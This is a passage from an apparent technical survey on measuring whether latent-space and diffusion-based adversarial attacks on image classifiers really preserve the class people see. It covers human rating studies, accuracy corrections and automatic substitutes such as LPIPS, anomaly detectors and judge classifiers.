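The effect on training gives some indirect evidence. Stutz and colleagues trained new networks on attacked pictures that kept their old labels. On both FONTS and EMNIST, these networks made fewer ordinary mistakes than normally trained networks when the pictures came from class-specific generators, but slightly more when they came from the shared generator. Stutz and colleagues attribute the increase to attacked pictures crossing the true class boundaries too often, which leaves the network training on wrong labels, for example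 a clear 9 labelled as a 4.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it, because the two kinds of generator may also have produced pictures of different quality. The smaller attack limit makes the result more convincing, since a weaker attack should have done less harm if the labels had been right. The experiment cannot measure the share of false labels, because even on FONTS, no rule gives the true class of a picture that comes from a trained generator instead of the original process.

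Kindermans and Staats object that the class-specific method assumes the classes are completely separate, when even in MNIST a 7 and a 1 can be impossible to tell apart. A perfect generator of 7s would sometimes produce a picture that most people read as a 1, and the attack would label it 7. A separate generator for each class is a useful safeguard, but it does not guarantee the class that people see. Using separate generators also removes the boundary between classes from the latent space, so researchers cannot use that boundary to measure how far a picture is from changing class.

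### From drawn shapes to photographs

These experiments show that accuracy measured against the old label can be badly wrong for a latent-space attack, even when the generator is perfect. We can't infer from them how often the attacks on Defense-GAN or MAD-VAE changed a digit's class, because that depends on the generator, the search and the budget. The finding that a good classifier has few real errors in latent space is harder to apply to photographs. *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, which proposes another explanation of adversarial examples, notes that the earlier evidence came from synthetic data and from small data sets such as EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA.

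Photographs have no rule like the crossing test, so work on them often has to assume that a true labelling function exists. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) explicitly assumes one that is valid only for realistic images. For those images only, it also makes the usual assumption that the label cannot change within the allowed distance. The restriction to realistic images doesn't help with a latent-space attack, which searches among them.

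Kindermans and Staats also mention the problem that some photographs have more than one correct label, such as an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. They trained on about 55 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, all with exact labels. They expect that a network trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

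The generator also gets worse as the pictures get more complicated, which reduces the benefit of training on attacked pictures. Stutz and colleagues found that training on attacked pictures from class-specific generators clearly improved ordinary accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST, but the benefit faded on Fashion-MNIST. On CelebA, most of the attacked faces did not look very realistic. An error on such a face may come from the generator's flaws, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier would treat a real photograph.

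Replacing a photograph with the closest image that a GAN can produce gives a similar image whose exact code is known. Researchers did this with part of ImageNet and used the results to develop DMAT, which trains a network on both pixel-space and latent-space attacks. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020 pointed out that DMAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training on new kinds of attack was much less clear on natural photographs, although these looked similar to the generated images. Each generated image takes its label from the photograph it replaced. The label is not computed from the code, and after an attack the code cannot be used to check whether the label is still correct.

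Computer-rendered scenes are a better compromise. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021) trained classifiers on half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects under varying camera positions and lighting. Its attack, CMA-Search, changes only the camera and the lights, so the object stays the same. This evolutionary search tries many settings and concentrates on those the classifier handles worst, so it needs no gradient through the rendering program.

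The classifiers did well on new random pictures, but CMA-Search found plenty of errors within the range of cameras and lights used for training. This result is less reassuring than the one on Squiggles. The much smaller training set may explain some of the difference, since the Squiggles network also made far more ordinary mistakes when it had less data. The label can be doubtful here too. A rendered chair is labeled a chair even if the picture shows only the underside of its seat, and a person might not be able to name the object from that view.

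## Asking people which class they see

Programs that draw curves or render chairs also label them, but a trained generator doesn't label its digits, faces and photographs, so people have to look at them and say which class they see. Researchers usually recruit these raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. The answers depend heavily on the attack, the task and how researchers run the study. In published studies, the share of recognisable attacked images that kept their class ranges from 9% to 100%.

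### The question and the possible answers

The simplest question is "Which digit do you see?", with one button for each class. A study could instead ask "Is this a 4?", much as Weissl and colleagues asked whether an image showed an instance of its original class. Yes-or-no answers are enough for valid-only accuracy, which depends only on whether the image still shows its original class, but true-label accuracy also requires knowing whether an image that got a "no" now shows the class that the classifier gave. The yes-or-no question also tells people what the image is supposed to show, which may well lead them to see a 4 in an unclear image.

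Raters also need a way to reject the image. Song and colleagues included an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or showed none of the classes. Without it, raters have to guess the class of an unreadable image. With ten digits, a random guess matches the original class one time in ten, so nine in ten unreadable images would count as class changes. If raters sort faces into two classes, half of the unreadable images would seem to have kept their class.

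ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list for raters. Riccio and Tonella offered four answers: the starting class (always pizza), the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, and no real-world object. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) offered the starting class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, and Riccio and Tonella's last two answers. A short list makes the task feasible, but it also suggests answers, because raters see the classifier's wrong class as an option even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

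### Votes and close calls

Careless raters inflate the share of class changes. Suppose 20% of the attacked digits really changed class, and one judgement in ten is a random click among the ten digits. The measured share is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%.

A majority vote removes most errors that raters make independently on clear digits. If each rater misreads such a digit 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong at most 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five at most 0.9%. Voting doesn't help with a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. If five people are each equally likely to see either digit, the majority will choose the 9 half the time, as one person would. For these images, the result depends on how the study treats close votes.

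In an invented batch of 100 attacked 4s, 60 are still clear 4s, 20 are now clear 9s, 15 are exactly halfway between 4 and 9, and 5 are unreadable. Raters make no mistakes on the clear ones. The table gives the average count under five rules. Raters have a "none of these" button under every rule except the first. The last column leaves out unreadable and undecided images.

| Rule | Kept | Changed | Unreadable | Undecided | Share changed |
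|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, no "none of these" button | 68.0 | 32.0 | – | – | 32% |
| One rater, or a simple majority of five | 67.5 | 27.5 | 5 | – | 29% |
| Two raters, disagreements discarded | 63.8 | 23.8 | 5 | 7.5 | 27% |
| Five raters, four votes needed for either verdict | 62.8 | 22.8 | 5 | 9.4 | 27% |
| Five raters, four votes needed only for a change | 72.2 | 22.8 | 5 | – | 24% |

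The share of class changes ranges from 24% to 32% across the rows, even though the images are the same. The range would be wider with more doubtful images, and real studies can have many. Riccio and Tonella's pairs of raters disagreed about 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the generator. Discarding these images leaves a sample that is easier to read than the attack's full output.

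### Blinding, checks and a baseline

A rater should not know the starting class, the classifier's answer or whether anyone attacked the image. Mixing images from many classes and sources helps hide all three. Riccio and Tonella mixed images from every generator in each survey, but all their digits had started as 5s. A rater who has just seen several 5s may read the next unclear digit as a 5.

Attention checks catch people who click at random. Riccio and Tonella put one image with an obvious answer in every survey and accepted only workers who got it right. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) used instructions that told workers to give particular answers to certain questions, and they rejected about 10% of the work because it showed that the worker hadn't read the instructions. They also included images with known labels, set a minimum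 time for each answer and threw out any task with more than 1% of its questions unanswered. Almost nobody failed on the known labels. But the check images are easy, so a worker who passes may still misread a badly drawn 4.

Song and colleagues tested their whole procedure on real MNIST digits, and the majority label was right for 99.6% of them. Generated digits are harder to read, so a study also needs a baseline of unattacked generated images. Suppose raters miss the intended class in 1% of real images, 9% of unattacked generated images and 30% of attacked images. Then about 8 of the 30 percentage points come from the generator's ordinary flaws and about 21 from the attack. Researchers can use this split to tell whether to improve the generator or restrict the search.

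### Attacks that request a class

Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit to attack each of two networks with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee protection against small pixel changes. A majority of the five raters saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images for one network and 88.8% for the other. The rates were far lower for 1s, at 48.3% and 57.3%, while 8s reached 96.8% and 96.3%. Without the 1s, the first network's average would be 90.8%.

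They also attacked adversarially trained networks, making 100 images for each pair of requested class and wrong answer. People saw the requested class in 85.2% of the digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces.

Song and colleagues call these percentages success rates, but they are the share of images shown to raters that kept the requested class. They don't mean that the classifiers failed on more than 84% of attempts, because the search restarts from new random codes until the classifier gives the wrong answer, so the raters saw only images that had already been misclassified. Song and colleagues print the percentages next to a pixel-space success rate of 10.4% on the same digit classifier. The two are not comparable, because the pixel-space rate is the share of all attacked images that the classifier got wrong.

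The labels have some independent support. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the digits that the raters had accepted. A version of the attacked network without adversarial training gave the requested class for 95.1% of them, so most of these digits were probably easy to read. But all five raters agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. If every rater were equally likely to dissent on every image, 50% unanimity would mean that each one dissented about 13% of the time, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5.

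Nobody rated unattacked 1s from this generator, so it is unclear whether it drew poor 1s to begin with or the search spoiled good ones. Dunn and colleagues came closer to a baseline. They retrained the generator so that random codes produced digits that the classifier misread, instead of searching over codes. This is not strictly a latent-space attack, but it raises the same question about labels. They rewarded the generator for fooling the classifier in only about a tenth of the training steps, because rewarding it more often made the digits unrealistic and could change their class.

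One study collected 100 human judgements for each pair of requested digit and wrong label, and counted an attack as successful only if people still saw the requested digit. Against a network with a certified defence, people saw the requested digit in 80% of the misclassified images. For the baseline, the study used the generator before it was retrained for the attack, and kept only the images that the classifier did not label as the requested digit. People saw the requested digit in 66% of those.

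The generator probably does worse before the attack than after it because of how the images were selected. Suppose the original generator draws the wrong digit in 2% of images, and the classifier reads all of those correctly but misreads 4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier disagrees with the requested label on about 59, made up of the generator's 20 mistakes and 39 of its own. Only those 39, or 66%, are real classifier errors. Selecting images where the classifier disagrees with the requested label also picks up the generator's mistakes, even without an attack, so a baseline should be a random sample of everything the generator produces.

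Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, report the highest agreement between people's labels and the original classes from a large sample. They attacked a scene classifier with StyleGAN, a GAN whose style codes control things such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and whose noise codes control fine detail. Three workers labelled each image in two sets of 2,400, one made by changing the style codes and the other by changing the noise codes. Each set had 200 images from each of 12 classes. The majority label matched the original class for 98.7% of the style images and 99.7% of the noise images. People could not recognise the other images, about 31 style and 7 noise, or saw them as something else.

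These attacks moved the codes very little. Each search took small steps, usually two to ten, and stopped as soon as the classifier was wrong. The generator may also have been unable to produce images of another class, because researchers often train StyleGAN on one category at a time. Poursaeed and colleagues, for example, describe a version trained only on bedrooms, which is unlikely to produce a kitchen.

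The raters saw only scenes, cars and cats. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts faces by gender, but there they asserted that coarse changes of style do not alter the gender, without testing it. The claim needed testing because Jalal and colleagues had found changes in facial hair when they attacked the same kind of classifier.

### Tools that search for failures

Software engineers build test generators to find images on which a classifier fails. Riccio and Tonella used 220 human assessors to compare five of these generators, with two assessors for each image. Each generator supplied 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also supplied 20 ImageNet pictures starting from a pizza. DeepJanus redraws digits as vector graphics and has no equivalent method for photographs. The table gives the share of recognisable images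 that kept their class.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing of the digit | 93% | 9% | – |

On MNIST, the two tools that work inside a generative model changed the class people saw in over 40% of cases, while the others rarely did. The house numbers are harder to interpret. DLFuzz adds slight noise to the pixels, and raters recognised 96% of the results as house numbers but saw only half of those as 5s. Many of the original photographs of 5s were probably unclear already, since they are only 32 pixels wide and may include neighbouring digits, and slight noise seldom turns a clear 5 into another clear digit. Ratings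 of the untouched photographs would show whether they were.

Some of the percentages come from very few images. Sinvad produced 20 pizza images. The two assessors agreed about 10 of them, recognised 6 of those, and saw a pizza in 5 of the 6. The table reports this as 83%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for such a sample runs from about 44% to 97%.

Maryam and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 364 assessors and again two per image. They used the same search program with three kinds of generator: a VAE, a GAN and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The program randomly mutates a set of codes, keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the original class, recombines them, and stops at the first image the classifier gets wrong. Each generator supplied 100 starting images for each task, and the program discarded any that the classifier got wrong before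 the attack.

The next table covers the larger of their two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of images that kept their class, the number that both assessors recognised, and the number that fooled the classifier.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 / 73 / 99 | 42 / 67 / 96 | 12 / 35 / 87 |
| House numbers | 8 / 26 / 66 | 15 / 30 / 83 | 4 / 22 / 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 / 12 / 39 | 5 / 22 / 69 | 37 / 54 / 87 |
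| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 / 14 / 14 | 23 / 71 / 85 | 46 / 82 / 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 / 20 / 25 | 44 / 86 / 99 | 63 / 73 / 73 |

In total, 1,104 images fooled a classifier. The assessors recognised 687 of them, and 363 kept their class, which is 53% of the recognised images but only 33% of all the images that fooled a classifier. Maryam and colleagues report the first kind of percentage, but the second is needed to judge how many of the claimed failures were real. It is a lower bound because the 417 images not counted as recognised include some on which the assessors disagreed. Maryam and colleagues also define agreement as both assessors choosing some class of the task, so an image that one called a 4 and the other a 9 may count as recognised but not as having kept its class.

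### Why the shares differ so much

One reason is how far each search could move. Poursaeed and colleagues took a few small steps. Song and colleagues penalised the search for moving any number in the code more than a small distance (0.1 for digits and 0.01 for house numbers) from its starting value. Sinvad adds random amounts to single numbers in the code, and Riccio and Tonella suspect that it did badly because it doesn't keep the values inside the generator within the range seen in training. But a code within the range can still lie between two classes. Maryam and colleagues kept their codes within such a range, and about half of the recognised images still changed class.

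A smaller step does not reliably keep the class from changing either. Maryam and colleagues found no clear effect of step size on the class. In their results, the larger step lowered the share of recognised images that kept their class in eight of the fifteen combinations of task and generator, and raised it in seven. Their program doubles the step whenever the search stalls, so a search that starts with small steps can still end far from its starting point.

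The information the generator receives about the class also matters. On house numbers, 84.2% of Song and colleagues' images kept their class, compared with 9% of Sinvad's. Song and colleagues gave the generator the requested class as an input and rewarded the search when a second classifier still saw that class. Sinvad's house-number VAE had neither safeguard. But a class input alone does not ensure that images keep their class. Maryam and colleagues' GAN had one, and on CIFAR-10 only 5 of its 22 recognised images kept their class. Their diffusion model received the class in a text prompt, but they weakened the prompt's influence during the attack, which may have made class changes more common.

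The share of images that keep their class also depends on the classifier. It was 80% when Dunn and colleagues attacked a network with a certified defence and 90% when they attacked an ordinary one. Riccio and Tonella mention that in one of their earlier studies, failures found in a good classifier were more often unrecognisable than those found in a poor one. Both results support the argument that a better classifier's apparent failures include a larger share of images that lost their class.

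The choice of starting class can matter as much as the choice of attack. With the same diffusion model and step size, 86% of recognised pizzas kept their class, compared with only 56% of teddy bears. Song and colleagues would have reported about 50% if they had tested only 1s, and about 97% if they had tested only 8s. Riccio and Tonella used one starting class for each dataset, so their figures are for attacks on 5s and pizzas.

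None of these five studies attacked Defense-GAN or MAD-VAE, and the shares vary too much to use a typical rate for those defences, so people need to label the actual disputed images.

### Looking real is a different question

Many papers on attacks report a human study with no question about the class. In SCOOTER, a 2025 framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, people judge whether an image looks real or modified. Shaar and colleagues asked eight participants the same kind of question about their Latent Transfer Attack. These studies measure whether people would notice an attack, which matters if the attacker has to avoid suspicion, but not which class people see.

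Studies that asked people both which class an image showed and whether it was real got very different answers to the two questions. In a second experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues, workers judged 70.8% of the style images to be real, compared with 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images, although nearly all of the style images had kept their class. Song and colleagues paired each attacked digit with a real one and asked which was synthetic. For one certified network, workers picked the attacked digit 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, although most of the attacked digits still showed the requested class.

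The clearest evidence comes from Dunn and colleagues, who showed workers ten images at a time and asked which one was generated. If the generator were perfect, workers would pick the wrong image 90% of the time. They picked the wrong one 53% of the time before retraining and about 50% after, so realism hardly changed. But the share of misclassified images that kept the requested class rose from 66% to 80%, which measuring realism alone would not have shown.

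### From a labelled sample to an accuracy figure

In all five studies, people labelled only images that had fooled a classifier. Their labels show what share of those failures were real, but are not enough to correct an accuracy figure, because some images on which the classifier kept its answer may also have changed class. A study of a defence should therefore have people label a random sample of the images that fooled the classifier and another of those that did not.

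Suppose a classifier still gives the original label to 400 of 1,000 attacked digits, so its reported robust accuracy is 40%. Raters label 100 of those 400 images and 100 of the other 600.

| | Scored as fooled | Scored as survived |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the group | 600 | 400 |
| Images labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Class changes found | 30 | 5 |
| Changes where the classifier gives the new class | 24 | 0 |
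| Estimated class changes in the whole group | 180 | 20 |
| Estimated changes where the classifier gives the new class | 144 | 0 |

About 200 of the 1,000 images have changed class. (Pooling the two samples would give 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, which is too low because the groups differ in size.) Of the 400 survivors, about 380 kept their class and have a correct answer. The two corrected figures are

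valid-only accuracy = 380 / (1,000 − 200) = 47.5%

true-label accuracy = (380 + 144) / 1,000 = 52.4%.

If the researchers had labelled only the images that fooled the classifier and assumed that the attack never changed the class people see in the others, they would have got 48.8% and 54.4%. The error is small here because such changes are rare among the images that did not fool the classifier, but finding that out requires labelling those images too.

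A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. If 30 in 100 change, the 95% interval for the rate in the whole group is about 22% to 40%, and if 5 in 100 change, it is about 2% to 11%. Using both intervals in the calculation gives roughly 44% to 51% for valid-only accuracy and 47% to 58% for true-label accuracy. The reported 40% is below both ranges, so even this small study would show that it understates the classifier's accuracy.

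The same study could not rank two similar defences. Quadrupling the number of labels only halves the width of the interval, so 120 changes in 400 images would still leave a range of about 26% to 35%. The reported gap between plain Defense-VAE and the best MAD-VAE variant is about one point. Detecting a difference that small in valid-only accuracy would take roughly 2,500 labels from each group for each defence.

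These intervals assume that the raters are always right. Let f be the share of unchanged images that raters wrongly call changed, and m the share of changed images that they miss. If the true share of changes is p, the measured share is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which gives

p = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f and m both at 5%, the correction lowers the share of changed images from 30% to 27.8% among the fooled images and from 5% to zero among the survivors. Raters could therefore have misread all five of the survivors they reported as changed. Valid-only accuracy rises only from 47.5% to 48.0%, but there is no longer any evidence that the classifier ignored a real change. When real changes are rare, most of the changes that raters report may be mistakes.

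The formula works only if f and m are known and are the same for every kind of image. Real digits give too low a value for f, because they are easier to read than attacked ones. Unattacked generated digits give a better estimate if several careful people have first agreed on what each one shows. Even then, a larger sample will not average out systematic mistakes, such as a tendency among raters to read an open-topped 9 as a 4.

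## Automatic substitutes for human judgement

A few hundred human labels are enough to correct an accuracy figure, but an attack that has to keep the class must check every image it tries. One run can try two million images, and only a computer can check that many. Researchers have several substitutes for o, the class that people see. Some restrict where the attack can search, and others judge the images it produces. None of them guarantees that people still see the original class, and some were originally designed for a different purpose.

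### Tighter budgets and learned distances

Morlock and Wang proposed a smaller ℓ2 budget or an unspecified different measure of distance. A smaller budget reduces class changes, but in latent space it also weakens the attack for a reason unrelated to the classifier. A generator rarely reproduces the original digit exactly, and this error uses up part of the budget, ε. If the closest image it can produce is at a distance r from the original, small moves away from that image are at right angles to the error, so the attack can go only about √(ε² − r²) further. With ε = 1.5 and r = 1, that leaves 1.1. If r is larger than ε, no latent code meets the limit, so the attack cannot start, but the digit still counts in the defence's favour. A budget of 1.5 would also have ruled out many of the images in Athalye and colleagues' attack on the idealised Defense-GAN, which needed an ℓ2 distance of 2.1 on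 average.

The best-known alternative to ℓ2 for photographs is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares two images by their activations in a network trained to classify photographs.

1. Pass both images through the network and record its internal values at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the values to a standard length and subtract those of one image from those of the other.
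3. Square the differences, multiply them by learned weights, average over positions and add up the layers.

LPIPS takes its weights from people's answers about which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. It therefore assigns a small distance to some harmless changes that ℓ2 penalises heavily, such as a slight shift, and an attack can use a maximum LPIPS distance as its limit. But those people judged similarity rather than class. Although closing the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, it alters only a small part of the picture, so it adds little to a distance averaged over positions. A new background can add more because it alters most positions, even though the class stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues' objection to distances also applies, since a distance that always matched the classes would already be a perfect classifier. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025)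 cites evidence that the standard perceptual measures do not always agree with human perception.

### Limits on the latent code

A limit on the code is easier to enforce than one on the image. Song and colleagues start from a random code z⁰ of m numbers and add this penalty to the attack's loss:

(1/m) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0).

The penalty is zero as long as every latent value stays within ε of its starting value, and grows with the excess beyond that. Song and colleagues added it mainly for variety, because without it the search might end at the same image of a class every time. If it also helps keep the image in its class, that is a side effect.

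A random code of m numbers from a normal distribution has a typical length of √m. If no number moves by more than 0.1, the code moves by at most 0.1√m, a tenth of that typical length. Whether a step of that size changes the class depends on where it starts. Under the same limit, a clear 4 may still be a 4 after a step in any direction, while a 4 with a nearly closed top may become a 9 after a much shorter step. Fazlija and colleagues regard such limits as a way to keep images natural, not close to the original.

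### Generators that take the class as an input

Song and colleagues put more weight on the generator itself. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, whose generator g(z, y) receives the desired class y along with the code. A third network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns to name the class of an image, and the generator's training rewards it for images to which c gives the requested class. To find an image of class y that the target classifier f labels t, the attack minimises

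−log f(t | g(z, y)) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (the penalty on the code),

where f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the confidences of the two classifiers, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term pulls the target classifier towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the auxiliary classifier on the requested one.

If the generator were ideal, g(z, y) would show class y for every z, and the target classifier f would be wrong whenever it predicted another class. Real generators are not this reliable. Song and colleagues argue that when f predicts a class other than y, f is still more likely to be wrong than the generator, but their argument depends on what they call strong assumptions. Their conclusion held for most digits in their study but not for the 1s in one of the attacks.

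The auxiliary classifier is a weaker check than it seems, because the generator learned to produce images that it accepts. This is a problem even if the auxiliary classifier is "relatively uncorrelated" with the target, as Song and colleagues hypothesise. If it wrongly accepts some slanted stroke as a 1, the generator may have learned to draw that stroke. The auxiliary classifier's confidence during the attack is then weak evidence of what people would see.

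### Diffusion attacks that try to hold the content fixed

Recent attacks on photographs combine several of these constraints. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, add a mask that protects the main object.

1. Compute which pixels mattered most for the correct class, using Grad-CAM, a standard method based on the classifier's gradients. Scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, which gives the mask m.
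2. Start from random noise and let a diffusion model remove a little of it.
3. Alter the partly cleaned picture by projected gradient descent, so that the classifier's loss rises.
4. Mix the result with a copy of the original photograph that carries the same amount of noise, as m · original + (1 − m) · altered picture.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Where the mask is 1, the final picture keeps the original pixels. But the mask comes from the classifier under attack, so it covers what that classifier relies on. If the classifier recognises horses partly by the grass around them, the mask protects the grass, and the attack can still change part of the horse.

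The paper measures closeness to the original with LPIPS and with SSIM, a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images. Three robust ImageNet classifiers fell below 1% accuracy on images with an LPIPS of about 0.05 and an SSIM of at least 0.97. Changes that small probably don't alter the class of most photographs, though they might obscure the difference between two breeds of dog.

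AdvDiffuser can also create faces from scratch. With no original image to preserve, the mask is zero everywhere, and the content depends on the class given to the diffusion model. The paper reports a success rate of 99.1% for these faces, against 91.1% for Song and colleagues' attack. That 91.1% is also the share of faces in which Song and colleagues' raters saw the requested class. The main text of *AdvDiffuser* describes no such rating, so its 99.1% is probably the share of faces that fooled the classifier, in which case the comparison is meaningless. The paper's other evidence on these faces is a better Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. A set of convincing faces can score well on FID even if many show the wrong gender.

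*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a caption to preserve the photograph's content. A captioning program describes the photograph, and the attack finds a noise code from which Stable Diffusion, given the caption, closely reproduces it. The attack then changes the code over ten steps to increase the classifier's loss minus a small penalty for the squared distance from the original photograph. No number in the code may change by more than 0.1, and the paper simply assumes that such a small change preserves the content.

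At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and combines the estimates as

w · (estimate with caption) + (1 − w) · (estimate without caption).

A larger w makes the picture follow the caption more closely. The attack uses the default of 7.5. Maryam and colleagues, whose diffusion attack often changed the class, set w to 3.5 for their starting images and 1.4 during the search. Even a large w constrains only what the caption mentions. If the caption for a photograph of a Chesapeake Bay retriever is "a dog on a lawn", a picture of a poodle fits it just as well.

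The caption-based attack fooled networks it had not been built on up to 59.5% of the time on average, compared with an error rate of 6.8% on the clean photographs. Every wrong label counts as a success, whatever the picture shows. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with five automatic scores that need no original for comparison, and the attacked images scored better than the clean photographs on all five. They attribute this partly to the retouched, attractive photographs on which some of these scores were developed. A score that improves under attack cannot show that the subject stayed the same. They print examples in which the subject changed, and suspect that poor captions caused this, but they don't count such cases.

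Fazlija and colleagues list both diffusion attacks among those evaluated only with automatic measures. Readers cannot tell from either paper's figures how many of the reported failures are valid adversarial examples.

### Anomaly detectors

Software engineers often filter generated images with an anomaly detector, a program that flags images unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE reconstructs images like its training data well and others badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. The detectors differ in how they set the threshold for flagging an image.

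SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images. The user chooses a false-alarm rate, and the distribution gives the matching threshold. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so about one ordinary image in 10,000 should fail. DAIV's decoder outputs a mean and a spread for every pixel, and its score reflects both. DAIV also needs a second set of images known to be anomalous, and it picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. For MNIST, the second set was Fashion-MNIST, so the threshold was chosen to separate digits from clothes.

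Neither calculation uses the class label. If an attack turns a 4 into a perfect 9, the VAE reconstructs it as well as any other 9, because it was trained on many 9s. The detector correctly passes the image, since a 9 is a normal digit. The mistake is to treat this result as evidence that the image is still a 4. Latent-space attacks have a further advantage against the detector because their images come from a generative model trained on much the same data.

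The results on MNIST show how badly this can mislead. The last column gives the share of recognisable images that people said had kept their class.

| Generator | Passed DAIV | Passed SelfOracle | Recognisable to people | Kept class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad (latent code) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
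| Feature Perturbations (generator layers) | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus (vector drawing) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

DAIV rejected most of the images from DLFuzz, although nearly all of them kept their class, and passed nearly all of those from Sinvad, although many had changed class. DLFuzz and DeepXplore often produce a slightly grey background, which no real MNIST image has, while a generator redraws the digit and leaves the background black. Filtering with DAIV would therefore have lowered the share of digits that kept their class. Across all five tools, that share was about 79% of the recognisable digits. Among those DAIV passed, it falls to about 73%, assuming that within each tool's output DAIV's verdict doesn't depend on whether the class changed.

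The gap is wider on house numbers, where both detectors passed all 100 of Sinvad's images but both human assessors still saw the original 5 in only about six.

Averaged over all the tools and datasets, the detectors passed 84% of the images and matched human judgement 78% of the time on whether an image was recognisable. This agreement doesn't cover the image's class. Most of the images were recognisable, so a program that accepted every image would have matched human judgement more often, 88% of the time when averaged in the same way.

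The assessors agreed in rejecting 95 images, of which DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Thirty of the 95 were house numbers drawn by DeepJanus, and DAIV rejected all of these and SelfOracle all but one. However, DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers look so unlike photographs that the detectors rejected practically all of them, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none. On ImageNet, both detectors accepted every image, including some that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the VAE's training on so many photographs, from which it learns textures and edges that let it reconstruct almost anything.

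A detector trained only on 4s would be more useful, because a clear 9 should then look anomalous. But ten such detectors, one for each digit, amount to a classifier, like the class-specific generators of Stutz and colleagues. The detectors' reliability depends on how accurately they classify attacked images.

### A second classifier as judge

The most direct substitute is another classifier h, which accepts an attacked image as valid if h(x′) = y. It is fast and differentiable, and it outputs a class. But if h is the target classifier f, no successful attack can be accepted, because success requires f(x′) ≠ y and acceptance requires f(x′) = y. Every error by f would then look like a real change of class, and the defence would appear perfect. A separate network that makes some of the same mistakes as f causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

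Song and colleagues tested other networks on the digits that raters had accepted, and the results indicate how much milder. The attack had targeted Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. They wanted to know whether it carried over to the other networks, but the figures also show how often each network, if used as a judge, would have accepted a valid adversarial example. In a second version of the attack, the search could also add noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel.

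| Network used as judge | Accuracy on real digits | Valid examples accepted | Valid examples accepted, with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Residual network, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| Residual network, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| First certified defence | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
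| Second certified defence | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Accuracy on real digits is a poor guide to how well a network judges attacked images. The second certified network misreads fewer than 2% of real digits, but would have rejected 37% of the valid examples with pixel noise. If 80% of an attack's images kept their class, and a judge accepted 77.1% of those and none of the others, the measured share that kept their class would be only 62%. The apparent share of class changes would rise from 20% to 38%. The table doesn't show how often a judge accepts an image that has lost its class, because people had already removed those images.

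Putting the judge inside the search creates the opposite error. On the hypothetical path from a 4 to a 9, people start seeing a 9 at 0.50 and the target classifier switches at 0.48. If the judge switches at 0.55, the search may go that far, and the images between 0.50 and 0.55 count as valid although people see a 9. If the judge switches at 0.45, the search has to stop there and misses the classifier's real errors between 0.48 and 0.50. Since a latent space has many directions, an attack that maximises the classifier's loss under this constraint will tend to find those in which the judge switches too late, in effect attacking both networks.

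The judge that guides the search should therefore not also score the result. A different network can score it, but the table suggests that even networks with different designs share some errors, which a vote among them would not remove. Robust networks are not a safe choice either, because they predicted people's answers poorly on the images designed to make them disagree.

### Vision-language models as judges

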